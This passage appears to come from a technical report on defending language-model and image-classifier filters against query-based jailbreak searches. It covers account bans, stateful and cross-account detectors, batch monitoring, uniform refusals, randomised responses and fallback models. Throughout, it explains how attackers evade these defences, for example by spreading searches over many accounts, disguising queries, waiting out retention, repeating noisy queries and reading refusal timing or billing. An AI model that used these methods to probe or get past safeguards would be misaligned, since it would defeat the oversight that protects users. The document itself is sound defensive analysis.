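Cunningham and colleagues' final filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If all those flags were mistakes, a programmer who sent 1,000 harmless requests a day would collect 20 flags in about 40 days, so a lifetime limit of 20 flags would eventually close every heavy user's account.

Counting flags per day largely solves that problem, because the programmer would average one flag every two days. But an attacker who stayed just below 20 flags a day could keep each account indefinitely. With 100 accounts, the 330,000 flags would take about 165 days. The ban would then work as an extra rate limit on flagged queries only.

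The share of an account's queries that the filter flags may be more informative than the number of flags. In the example with 16,500 accounts, each account sends 40 queries before it is banned, and the filter flags 20 of them. An honest user with the average flag rate would send about 40,000 queries before reaching 20 flags.

An attacker could hide a high share of flagged queries by adding harmless ones. Lowering the share to 0.05% would take 2,000 queries for every flag, or 660 million in total, which would cost \$330,000 at the price AISI paid per query. However, the developer can't set the limit that low, because some honest users draw far more flags than average. If the filter flagged 2% of a toxicologist's requests, a limit high enough to accommodate the toxicologist would also let through an attacker who sent 50 queries per flag. The search would then cost about \$8,250.

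A fixed limit on flags also causes problems for organisations that share one account. The company with 100,000 requests a day would get about 50 flags a day and exceed a limit of 20 before noon. A limit that grows with traffic would fix this, but a single prober inside the company could then hide among everyone else's flags. OpenAI's user identifiers address this if the company assigns them reliably.

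Even an accurate rule can ban mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of accounts belongs to attackers, and the rule catches a fraction $d$ of those accounts and a fraction $f$ of honest ones, the share of bans that hit attackers is

$$
\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.
$$

Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a ban rule flags 99% of them and 0.1% of honest accounts. It would ban 99 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so only 9% of the bans would be correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to cut the error rate for honest accounts to 0.01%. Alternatively, staff could review the roughly 1,100 flagged accounts before banning anyone, which would take about 370 hours at 20 minutes each.

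The result changes if one attacker needs a large network of accounts. If the search uses 16,500 of the million accounts, about 94% of the accounts banned under the same rule are the attacker's. This assumes that the rule still catches 99% of the attacker's accounts when each has sent only 40 queries.

### Identity checks and what an attacker can copy

A developer can make it harder to open many accounts by asking for something that is difficult to obtain in bulk. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives a valid credit card, a phone number and an account fee as examples. Each requirement also keeps out some honest people, and none prevents an attacker from using other people's accounts.

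*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for wanting evidence that is difficult to copy. It considers tasks for which every answer that is useful to an honest person is also of some use to an attacker, such as finding weaknesses in software. A response has a value between 0 and 1 to the honest user, $u_B$, and another to the attacker, $u_M$. If the system can choose its responses at random from a distribution $\mu$ and must give honest users an average value of at least $q$, the least help that it can give an attacker is

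$$
\Gamma(q)=\min_{\mu:\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[u_B]\ge q}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[u_M].
$$

In an invented example, a refusal is worth nothing to either an honest user or an attacker. General advice is worth 0.6 to the honest user and 0.2 to the attacker, and a full analysis is worth 1.0 and 0.9. To give honest users an average of 0.8 while helping attackers as little as possible, the system should give general advice half the time and a full analysis the other half, which gives attackers an average of 0.55.

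The paper proves that the system cannot reduce this minimum by asking more questions or consulting the user's history if the attacker can imitate an honest user exactly. The system can do better only with evidence that the attacker cannot copy and that predicts how the person will use the answer. An identity check is only a partial solution, because the system can know who someone is without knowing what they plan to do.

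This result doesn't rule out detecting someone probing a filter. Someone who triggers hundreds of thousands of flags cannot imitate an honest user perfectly, though someone asking one plausible question might. Monitoring may therefore be better at catching the search for a jailbreak than at recognising a harmful purpose behind an ordinary request.

### How stateful detection works on images

Most filters are stateless, meaning that they judge each input without reference to earlier ones. A stateful detector keeps a record of past queries and checks whether new ones resemble them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built theirs on the observation that attackers send long series of nearly identical pictures, because they have to test many small changes to the same image. Their detector works in four steps:

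1. A neural network, $E$, converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to pictures that look alike, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter.
2. The system stores this list in a history for the account.
3. For each new picture $x$, it finds the 50 most similar pictures in that history, $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$, and calculates the average distance

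$$
D(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_j)\rVert .
$$

4. If $D(x)$ falls below a threshold, the system reports an attack, clears the history and can close the account.

The researchers set the threshold so that submitting the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in random order would trigger the detector on 0.1% of the pictures. The training set has 50,000 pictures, so an honest user who submitted a similar collection would trigger about 50 false reports and lose their account after the first one. The researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

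The next table shows how many times the detector reported each attack before the attack produced one misclassified picture. Each report closes an account, so the last column is also roughly the number of accounts an attacker needs. The first four attacks had to produce a specific wrong label, while the last could produce any wrong label.

| Attack | Success | Queries | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
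| Label-only attack from Ilyas and colleagues | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Label-only attack, with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Label-only attack, disguised by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack prepared partly on a local copy | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

In the first three rows, the detector reported an attack about once every 51 queries. This is the fastest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and starts again after each report. The fourth attack averaged 138 queries per report. It used a network to alter each picture enough to look new to the detector while keeping its label, a strategy Chen, Carlini and Wagner call query blinding. The detector's similarity network made a large difference here, since a simpler detector that compared pixel values directly reported the same attack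 only 12 times.

The defence makes a successful attack more expensive but not impossible. Getting 97 accounts may be a serious obstacle for someone who needs a credit card for each, but at \$1 an account they cost \$97 in total.

Closing an account also gives the attacker information. If a ban follows a particular query, the attacker can infer that the detector classified that picture as similar to earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each account by sending 50 queries and then others that each have a 1-in-18 chance of triggering the ban. They estimate that learning enough about the detector this way would still take thousands of accounts.

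The developer can reduce this leak by delaying the ban. If it closes accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, and no account sends more than $2^{20}$ queries, a ban can happen at no more than 21 points. Each ban then reveals at most $\log_2 21\approx4.4$ bits. But the delay gives the attacker extra queries and could halve the number of accounts needed for a direct attack.

### How long the detector remembers

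An attacker who knew exactly when the detector was about to report an attack could use a single account by pausing each time until the system deleted the earlier queries. If the attack would otherwise trigger $d$ reports and the system keeps each query for $t$ hours, the total wait is about $d\,t$ hours. With 97 reports and 100-hour retention, that is 9,700 hours, or about 404 days.

If the system instead keeps a fixed number of queries, the attacker can push old ones out by sending unrelated pictures. With a memory of 10,000 queries, the attack would take about 970,000 queries and cost about \$1,500 at \$1.50 per thousand, compared with \$20 without the detector.

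Storage is cheap by comparison. An account that sent 1,800 pictures a minute for 100 hours would produce 10.8 million of the 256-number lists, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate would cost at most 14 cents a month to store.

Eykholt and colleagues tested a version of Blacklight, described below, whose memory held only 50 queries. When they inserted enough unrelated pictures between the attack's queries, the attack succeeded almost every time. An attacker who didn't know the size of the memory would have to guess, and a guess that was too low would lead to detection.

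### Comparing queries from different accounts

An attacker can evade a system that keeps a separate history for each account by dividing a series of similar pictures among many accounts. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to compare each picture with stored queries from all accounts. Comparing one picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on their server, so they compared short fingerprints instead.

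Blacklight first rounds the picture's colour values, which removes very small changes. It then cuts the values into overlapping runs, usually of 20 values each. A one-way hash function converts each run into a number that can't practically be converted back. Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint and flags a new picture if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries with any stored fingerprint.

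A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, so the fingerprints of the original and changed pictures usually remain almost identical. The hash function also uses a secret value, so an attacker can't work out which parts of the picture to change.

In tests against five attacks, Blacklight usually detected the search after two to six queries. The exception was the Boundary Attack, which starts from a different picture and took up to 40 queries on average to detect. Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries in each of the other attacks, while the earlier detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner flagged less than 2%. That figure is low mostly because of the earlier detector's design. If it clears its history after every report, it can flag at most one query in 51.

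Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to reject detected queries instead of closing accounts. An honest user then loses one response to a false match, and the defence works even if the attacker has thousands of accounts. In their tests, no attack succeeded against Blacklight even when the attacker persisted after detection, whereas 78–100% succeeded against the earlier detector.

Blacklight did less well in experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful if it changed the label before the first detection. With the 50-query memory and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Square Attack succeeded in 24 of 100 trials, after about 12 queries on average. A detector that needs several queries to recognise a pattern can't stop an attack that succeeds before then.

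Comparing everyone's queries could also produce more false matches, because each new picture has more chances to resemble an old one. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 landmark photographs and 4,890 recordings of spoken commands. This is encouraging, but research collections contain mostly distinct examples. False matches may be more common on a real service, where thousands of people may upload the same popular picture and one person may upload several crops of a photograph.

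A developer can tolerate more of this variety by requiring a closer match, but the detector then misses more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that designers had usually chosen similarity measures and thresholds by hand. The paper derives upper limits on how many attack queries a general class of such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

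The reported detection rates measure these systems' performance against the attacks their designers tried. Feng, Hooda and colleagues later defeated such systems with attacks that adapted to them (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure against Black-box Attacks*, 2023).

Detectors of this type also can't detect work that an attacker does elsewhere. Someone can train a copy of a classifier on varied, ordinary-looking pictures without ever sending a suspicious series of queries, then develop the attack on the copy. Chen, Carlini and Wagner discuss PRADA, an earlier system designed to detect copying from the distribution of distances between an account's queries. An attacker could add dummy queries to make that distribution look normal.

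### Monitoring across queries to a language model

Honest users of language models often send near-identical inputs, which stateful image detectors assume is rare. A company may attach the same 2,000-word instruction to every customer's question, and a programmer may resubmit a file after changing one line. Software can already find similar texts, and Li and colleagues adapted their fingerprints from programs that detect plagiarism and spam, but similarity alone would be weak evidence of an attack.

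UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, for two reasons. First, the automated search for attack texts exploits a general weakness of classifiers, so a developer that blocks one text can expect the search to find another. Second, the search triggers many flags before it succeeds, and these can help reveal the attack even though the filter allows the final text.

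Davies and colleagues count a ban for repeated flags as a simple form of batch-level monitoring. They also suggest borrowing methods from cybersecurity, such as combining several sources of data and analysing traffic both as it arrives and afterwards. Such a system doesn't depend on every filter decision being correct.

The volume of flags might reveal a search even if the attacker spreads it over thousands of accounts. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000. A search that draws 330,000 flags in nine days adds about 37,000 a day, which raises the daily total about eightfold. If the attacker spreads the same search over 660 days, it adds 500 flags a day, a 10% increase that could pass for ordinary variation.

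On a service with a billion requests a day, even the faster search would raise the number of flags by only 7%, so the developer would have to group flagged requests, for example by shared text, payment details or network addresses. This could link unrelated people, and an automatic ban could treat them all as one attacker. If a jailbreak circulates on a public forum, hundreds of unrelated people may submit the same text within a day, and students at one university may share a network address.

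To prevent the jailbreak, a monitor must detect the search while it is still under way, because the finished attack text should draw few flags. If the search is detected later, a developer that has kept the queries can still look for the successful text and block it. Anthropic's early analysis found that training a classifier on successful attack texts may also help it detect new ones.

Nobody has published a test of how well batch-level monitoring would have caught AISI's search. The experiment shows that the search produced suspicious traffic, but not how soon a monitor would have detected it or how many honest users the monitor would have flagged. The researchers also had no reason to make the search less conspicuous, and the image detectors looked strongest before attackers adapted to them.

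A monitor can't compare a new query with records that the developer has deleted, so a slow search can outlast a short retention period. Keeping records longer means storing more information about people who have done nothing wrong. Fingerprints reduce how much readable text a developer has to store, but they don't remove the conflict between detecting slow searches and protecting privacy. Li and colleagues suggest resetting Blacklight's records and its secret value about once a day, after which new fingerprints no longer match old ones.

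Some customers also require the provider to keep no record of their requests. For them, the provider could keep only a daily count of flags for each account. This would reveal little about what anyone wrote and support the bans and flag limits described above. But it wouldn't show whether flags on different accounts came from the same search.

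## Changing what the filter returns

To recognise a search spread across many queries, a developer needs records that it may have to delete. It can instead make each response less useful to a prober by giving every refusal the same form, withholding scores, adding randomness, or replacing refusals with weaker or false answers. These measures don't require a history of earlier queries, but honest users get the same responses and so lose the same information.

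### Uniform refusals

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look much the same whether a classifier or the model itself produced them. When almost every query fails, hiding which component refused removes most of the information in a response, but the prober can still see whether a request got an answer.

McKenzie and colleagues expect uniform refusals to prevent their more successful attack, which dealt with the stages one at a time. Uniform refusals wouldn't prevent the attack they prepared on a substitute pipeline, which used no stage information. They say that attack takes about 40 queries, which makes it harder to catch through monitoring. To make such attacks less likely to transfer, they suggest building filters that differ from anything an attacker can download, by training them on proprietary data or starting from an unpublished model. Uniform refusals would also do little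 against an attacker who already has a reliable way past the model's own refusals, as AISI's researchers did, because almost every refusal that attacker sees comes from a filter.

A single fixed message would not make refusals uniform, because the model's own refusals vary. They are written in the user's language, mention the subject, and may offer help with a safer part of the task. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest prompting the guarded model to write the filter's refusals too. These would probably still differ from its usual refusals, since the model may word a refusal differently when instructed to refuse. It would also have to read the blocked request to mention the subject, which means an attacker's text can influence the refusal.

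The consistency of a model's refusals is even harder to imitate. A model that declines a borderline request 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of declining it ten times in a row, while a deterministic filter blocks it every time.

Billing data can also show the stage at which a request was refused. Anthropic reports how many tokens the model read and wrote, and a count of zero output tokens shows that the refusal came before the answer began. Whether Anthropic charges for such a refusal depends on its category, so the charges would still give a clue to the category if it were removed from the response. Customers need these figures to check what they owe.

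Making all refusals take equally long mainly adds delay. Suppose an input classifier takes 0.2 seconds and the model finishes its answer after 10 seconds. A block by the input classifier then arrives long before a block at the end of the answer. If the system runs every stage even after an early block, as McKenzie and colleagues propose, it generates about 500 unused answers per million requests at a refusal rate of 0.05%, which takes little extra compute. But a person whose harmless question trips the filter waits 10 seconds for a refusal.

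Running every stage still leaves timing differences, because a model that declines may need only a second to write its refusal. The developer could hold every refusal until the 10-second mark. Hiding the output classifier's blocks is harder, because users have already read the first half of a streamed answer when the classifier stops it. The system would have to hold back every answer until the check was complete, so everyone would wait 10 seconds for the first word instead of half a second. A developer who won't accept that delay can still disguise whether the input classifier or the model refused, but the output classifier's blocks will remain recognisable.

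### Withholding scores

When a filter hides its scores, an attack takes more queries, though the increase is smaller than it once was. An attacker can sometimes rebuild a rough score from the yes-or-no responses. If a picture is near the decision boundary, the attacker can submit slightly altered copies and use the share that the filter blocks as a score. With 100 copies, the standard error of that share is at most 5 percentage points. Far from the boundary, all 100 copies get the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

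If the filter returns only a decision such as "blocked" instead of a score, honest customers can no longer choose their own threshold. A children's education service may want to block anything doubtful, while a crisis helpline has to let people describe violence and self-harm. With scores, both can use the same filter. Scores also let a moderator with 1,000 blocked posts review the most doubtful ones first. Severity levels like Microsoft's would preserve some of these uses while revealing less than a score.

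### Random responses

Suppose a filter reverses each response with probability $\eta$, independently every time. An attacker can send the same query $n$ times and go by the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, gives

$$
P(\text{majority wrong})\ \le\ e^{-2n\left(\frac12-\eta\right)^2}.
$$

For $\eta=0.2$ the right-hand side is $e^{-0.18n}$. It falls to 1% when

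$$
n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 100}{0.18}\approx 25.6,
$$

so 26 repeats are enough. The bound is cautious, and an exact calculation shows that 13 would do.

For a given accuracy, noise therefore multiplies the number of queries by a constant. Longer searches need more repeats, because each response is another chance for an error, but the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the search's length. A binary search of 14 steps needs 41 repeats per step for a 99% chance of being entirely correct, or 574 queries in total. A search that relied on 660,000 responses would need 101 repeats of each. Many searches tolerate some errors and so need fewer repeats.

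Noise also makes account bans more effective, because an attacker who has to repeat each query gets flagged more often. An attacker who would lose 16,500 accounts without noise would lose about 429,000 if every query took 26 attempts.

Random reversals do serious damage to the filter itself, however. The table assumes a filter that would otherwise make no mistakes.

| Chance of reversal | Repeats for at most 1% error | Harmless requests refused, per million | Chance that a harmful request passes within 10 attempts |
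|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 50,000 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 200,000 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 231 | 400,000 | 99.4% |

Even the first row has 100 times as many refusals as Cunningham and colleagues' final system, and an attacker could get a harmful request through just by resending it. A usable filter would have to confine the randomness to doubtful cases, for example by shifting the threshold slightly for each query. Clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests would then get the same response every time.

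Some early work on security filters favoured randomness. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to both the training and the use of a classifier, and reported better resistance to evasion on spam and network-intrusion data. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated a detector whose feedback depended partly on a random number. The randomness had the most effect where the detector's component models disagreed, and a prober might not know that the feedback was partly random.

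A developer can make repeated queries useless by fixing the noise for each input. The filter could calculate the random reversal from a secret key and the input, so that the same picture always gets the same response. But changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a new input with new noise. The attacker can then take the majority over 26 nearly identical pictures instead of 26 copies, as long as none of the changes moves a picture across the boundary. Calculating the noise from a rounded version of the picture would force the attacker to make larger changes, which are more likely to move a picture across the boundary.

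### Whether randomness helps the persistent

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who keep retrying the same input. If a random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, it labels it correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. For $p=0.95$, that is 36% after 20 attempts and 0.6% after 100. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who ask until a parent gives in. A deterministic classifier that gets 95% of such pictures right still gets 95% right after 100 attempts, because it gives the same picture the same label every time.

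They tested the argument on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this defence was less resistant to repeated attempts than a version that reused the same noise every time, even when each decision combined 100 copies.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether the randomness still helped against stronger attackers by comparing random and deterministic versions of three defences under white-box attack. For two defences, the versions were about equally robust. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. Its random version classified 88% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the deterministic one. Alternating between just two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched full randomness.

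These experiments covered only image classifiers, and their persistent attacker faces no penalty for failing. An attacker who loses an account after 20 flags would find it harder to make 100 attempts. Lucas and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that randomness makes query-based black-box attacks harder. The findings are compatible because noise can slow the search for an attack and still give an attacker who has found an unreliable one more chances to succeed.

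Anthropic's preliminary work on language-model filters points to the opposite conclusion from Lucas and colleagues. After repeating AISI's automated search, the company found that randomly serving one of two similarly trained classifiers may improve robustness, even though each is vulnerable alone. Davies and colleagues reported this without figures in a short list of early findings.

A possible reason is that the two classifiers have different weaknesses. If a text gets past one but not the other, it passes half of the time, and a searcher who sees a block can't tell whether the latest change failed or the other classifier happened to respond. Five independent attempts with that text would still give a 97% chance of at least one success. The developer could prevent this by running both classifiers on every request and blocking it if either flags it, but that would roughly double the computation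 needed for screening and could nearly double the false positives. Using one at random keeps computation and false positives at about the level of a single classifier.

The same list includes the two findings from the previous section, that a filter may do better if it reads the main model's internal activations or trains on successful attack texts. Reading activations may help by making effective attack texts harder to find. The list gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether any of the three measures would double the number of queries a search needs or multiply it by a hundred. It also doesn't include their effect on harmless requests.

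### Decoys, delays and weaker models

A refusal shows an attacker that an attempt failed. The filter can hide the failure by returning a decoy, a wrong or useless answer that looks genuine. The attacker then has to check each answer, which is hardest for the novices who most need the model's help. An expert can spot many decoys by asking about things they already know.

Honest users, like novices, would have trouble recognizing a decoy answer. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of requests, 500 of every million requests would receive false answers without a warning. A pharmacist who gets a refusal can look up a dose elsewhere, but one who gets a decoy may use the false dose.

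A delayed penalty, such as OpenAI's temporary removal of access to its cybersecurity models, still tells users that some query triggered it, but not which one. An honest customer may have to search thousands of earlier requests to find it.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic document transfers to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, as of May 2026, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic and was still working on its notifications. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide to OpenAI's command-line coding tool, reports that users saw a notice when the tool rerouted them and could report a mistake. For some GPT-5.6 requests, OpenAI lets users choose whether to switch models. It tells them that extra safety checks can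 take time and that a faster model is available but may handle complex requests less well.

Customers of Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they ask for a fallback. They can let Anthropic choose the model or name up to three from a permitted list. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as the permitted models for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. The response identifies the model that answered, marks where it took over, and gives the category of the refusal if there is one. A prober therefore learns about as much from a marked fallback as from a refusal, but an honest user usually gets an answer from the fallback.

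One feature of Anthropic's system reduces what a prober can learn. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually skip the original model and go straight to the weaker one for about an hour, so the prober learns nothing new from them about the original model's filter. Anthropic introduced the feature to avoid paying repeatedly for attempts that would predictably fail, and it applies only to requests that ask for a fallback.

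When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development visible, it chose a fallback to Opus 4.8 and promised that users would see this "every time it happens", according to a statement Willison quotes. Neither company lists decoy answers among the measures described here. Documentation can't rule out covert measures, though, because a company relying on secrecy would have a reason not to document them.

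### The dispute over opaque responses

Anthropic originally argued for an invisible safeguard partly for the sake of honest users, because it expected the narrower filter to produce very few false positives. When the company made the safeguard visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A researcher might reasonably prefer a hidden filter that affects 300 requests per million to a visible one that affects 3,000.

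Fortune (2026) reports that the decision to obscure the safeguard upset many researchers. People who compare AI models need to know which results came from a weakened one. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of a test correctly, a weaker one answers 50%, and a fifth of the questions go to the weaker model. The combined score is 74%, and a tester who doesn't know about the switch would attribute it to the strong model. UK AISI's evaluation software lets testers declare fallback models in advance and records a refusal if every model declines, but it can do this only because Anthropic's responses report what happened.

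Debugging needs similar detail. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists ordinary defensive work that triggered OpenAI's cybersecurity warning, including checking how a program stores its passwords and assessing a known flaw in a software component. An engineer who sees the warning at least knows why the tool has slowed down. OpenAI acknowledges that its restrictions have created friction for people working in good faith, and it offers identity verification for higher-risk security work. An engineer who received silently degraded answers would have no reason to apply for verification.

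Visible responses also help outsiders notice over-blocking. The reporter who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" could see the switch to a weaker model. If the model had given a vaguer answer instead, the reporter might have concluded that it was bad at biology. Anthropic can count its filter's interventions privately, but it has to decide for itself which ones were mistakes.

Wrongly blocked requests are harder for an auditor to find when the system degrades its answers instead of visibly refusing. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 harmless requests to a filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them. With visible refusals, the auditor finds about five. If the system degrades those five answers instead, the auditor has to judge the quality of all 10,000. A judge who mistakes 1% of normal answers for degraded ones would report about 100 false cases, making the five real ones hard to pick out. Randomness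 also makes auditing harder. Lucas and colleagues argue for deterministic defences partly because they are easier to evaluate. If each test has to be repeated 26 times, an auditor needs 26 times as many requests, just as an attacker does.

Developers could give every refused caller the same message and explain the reason only to those who ask. Anthropic and OpenAI already use request identifiers to investigate complaints, so support staff could look up which filter acted without the API including that information in every refusal. Appealing would be practical for an honest customer, who may need to do it only once, but hardly for an attacker who would have to file 330,000 appeals. But a service with 10 million requests a day and a 0.05% refusal rate refuses 5,000 of them. If a tenth of those callers appealed and each case took ten minutes, staff would spend about 83 hours a day on appeals,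 and a customer with a broken product would have to wait for an explanation that now comes with the refusal.
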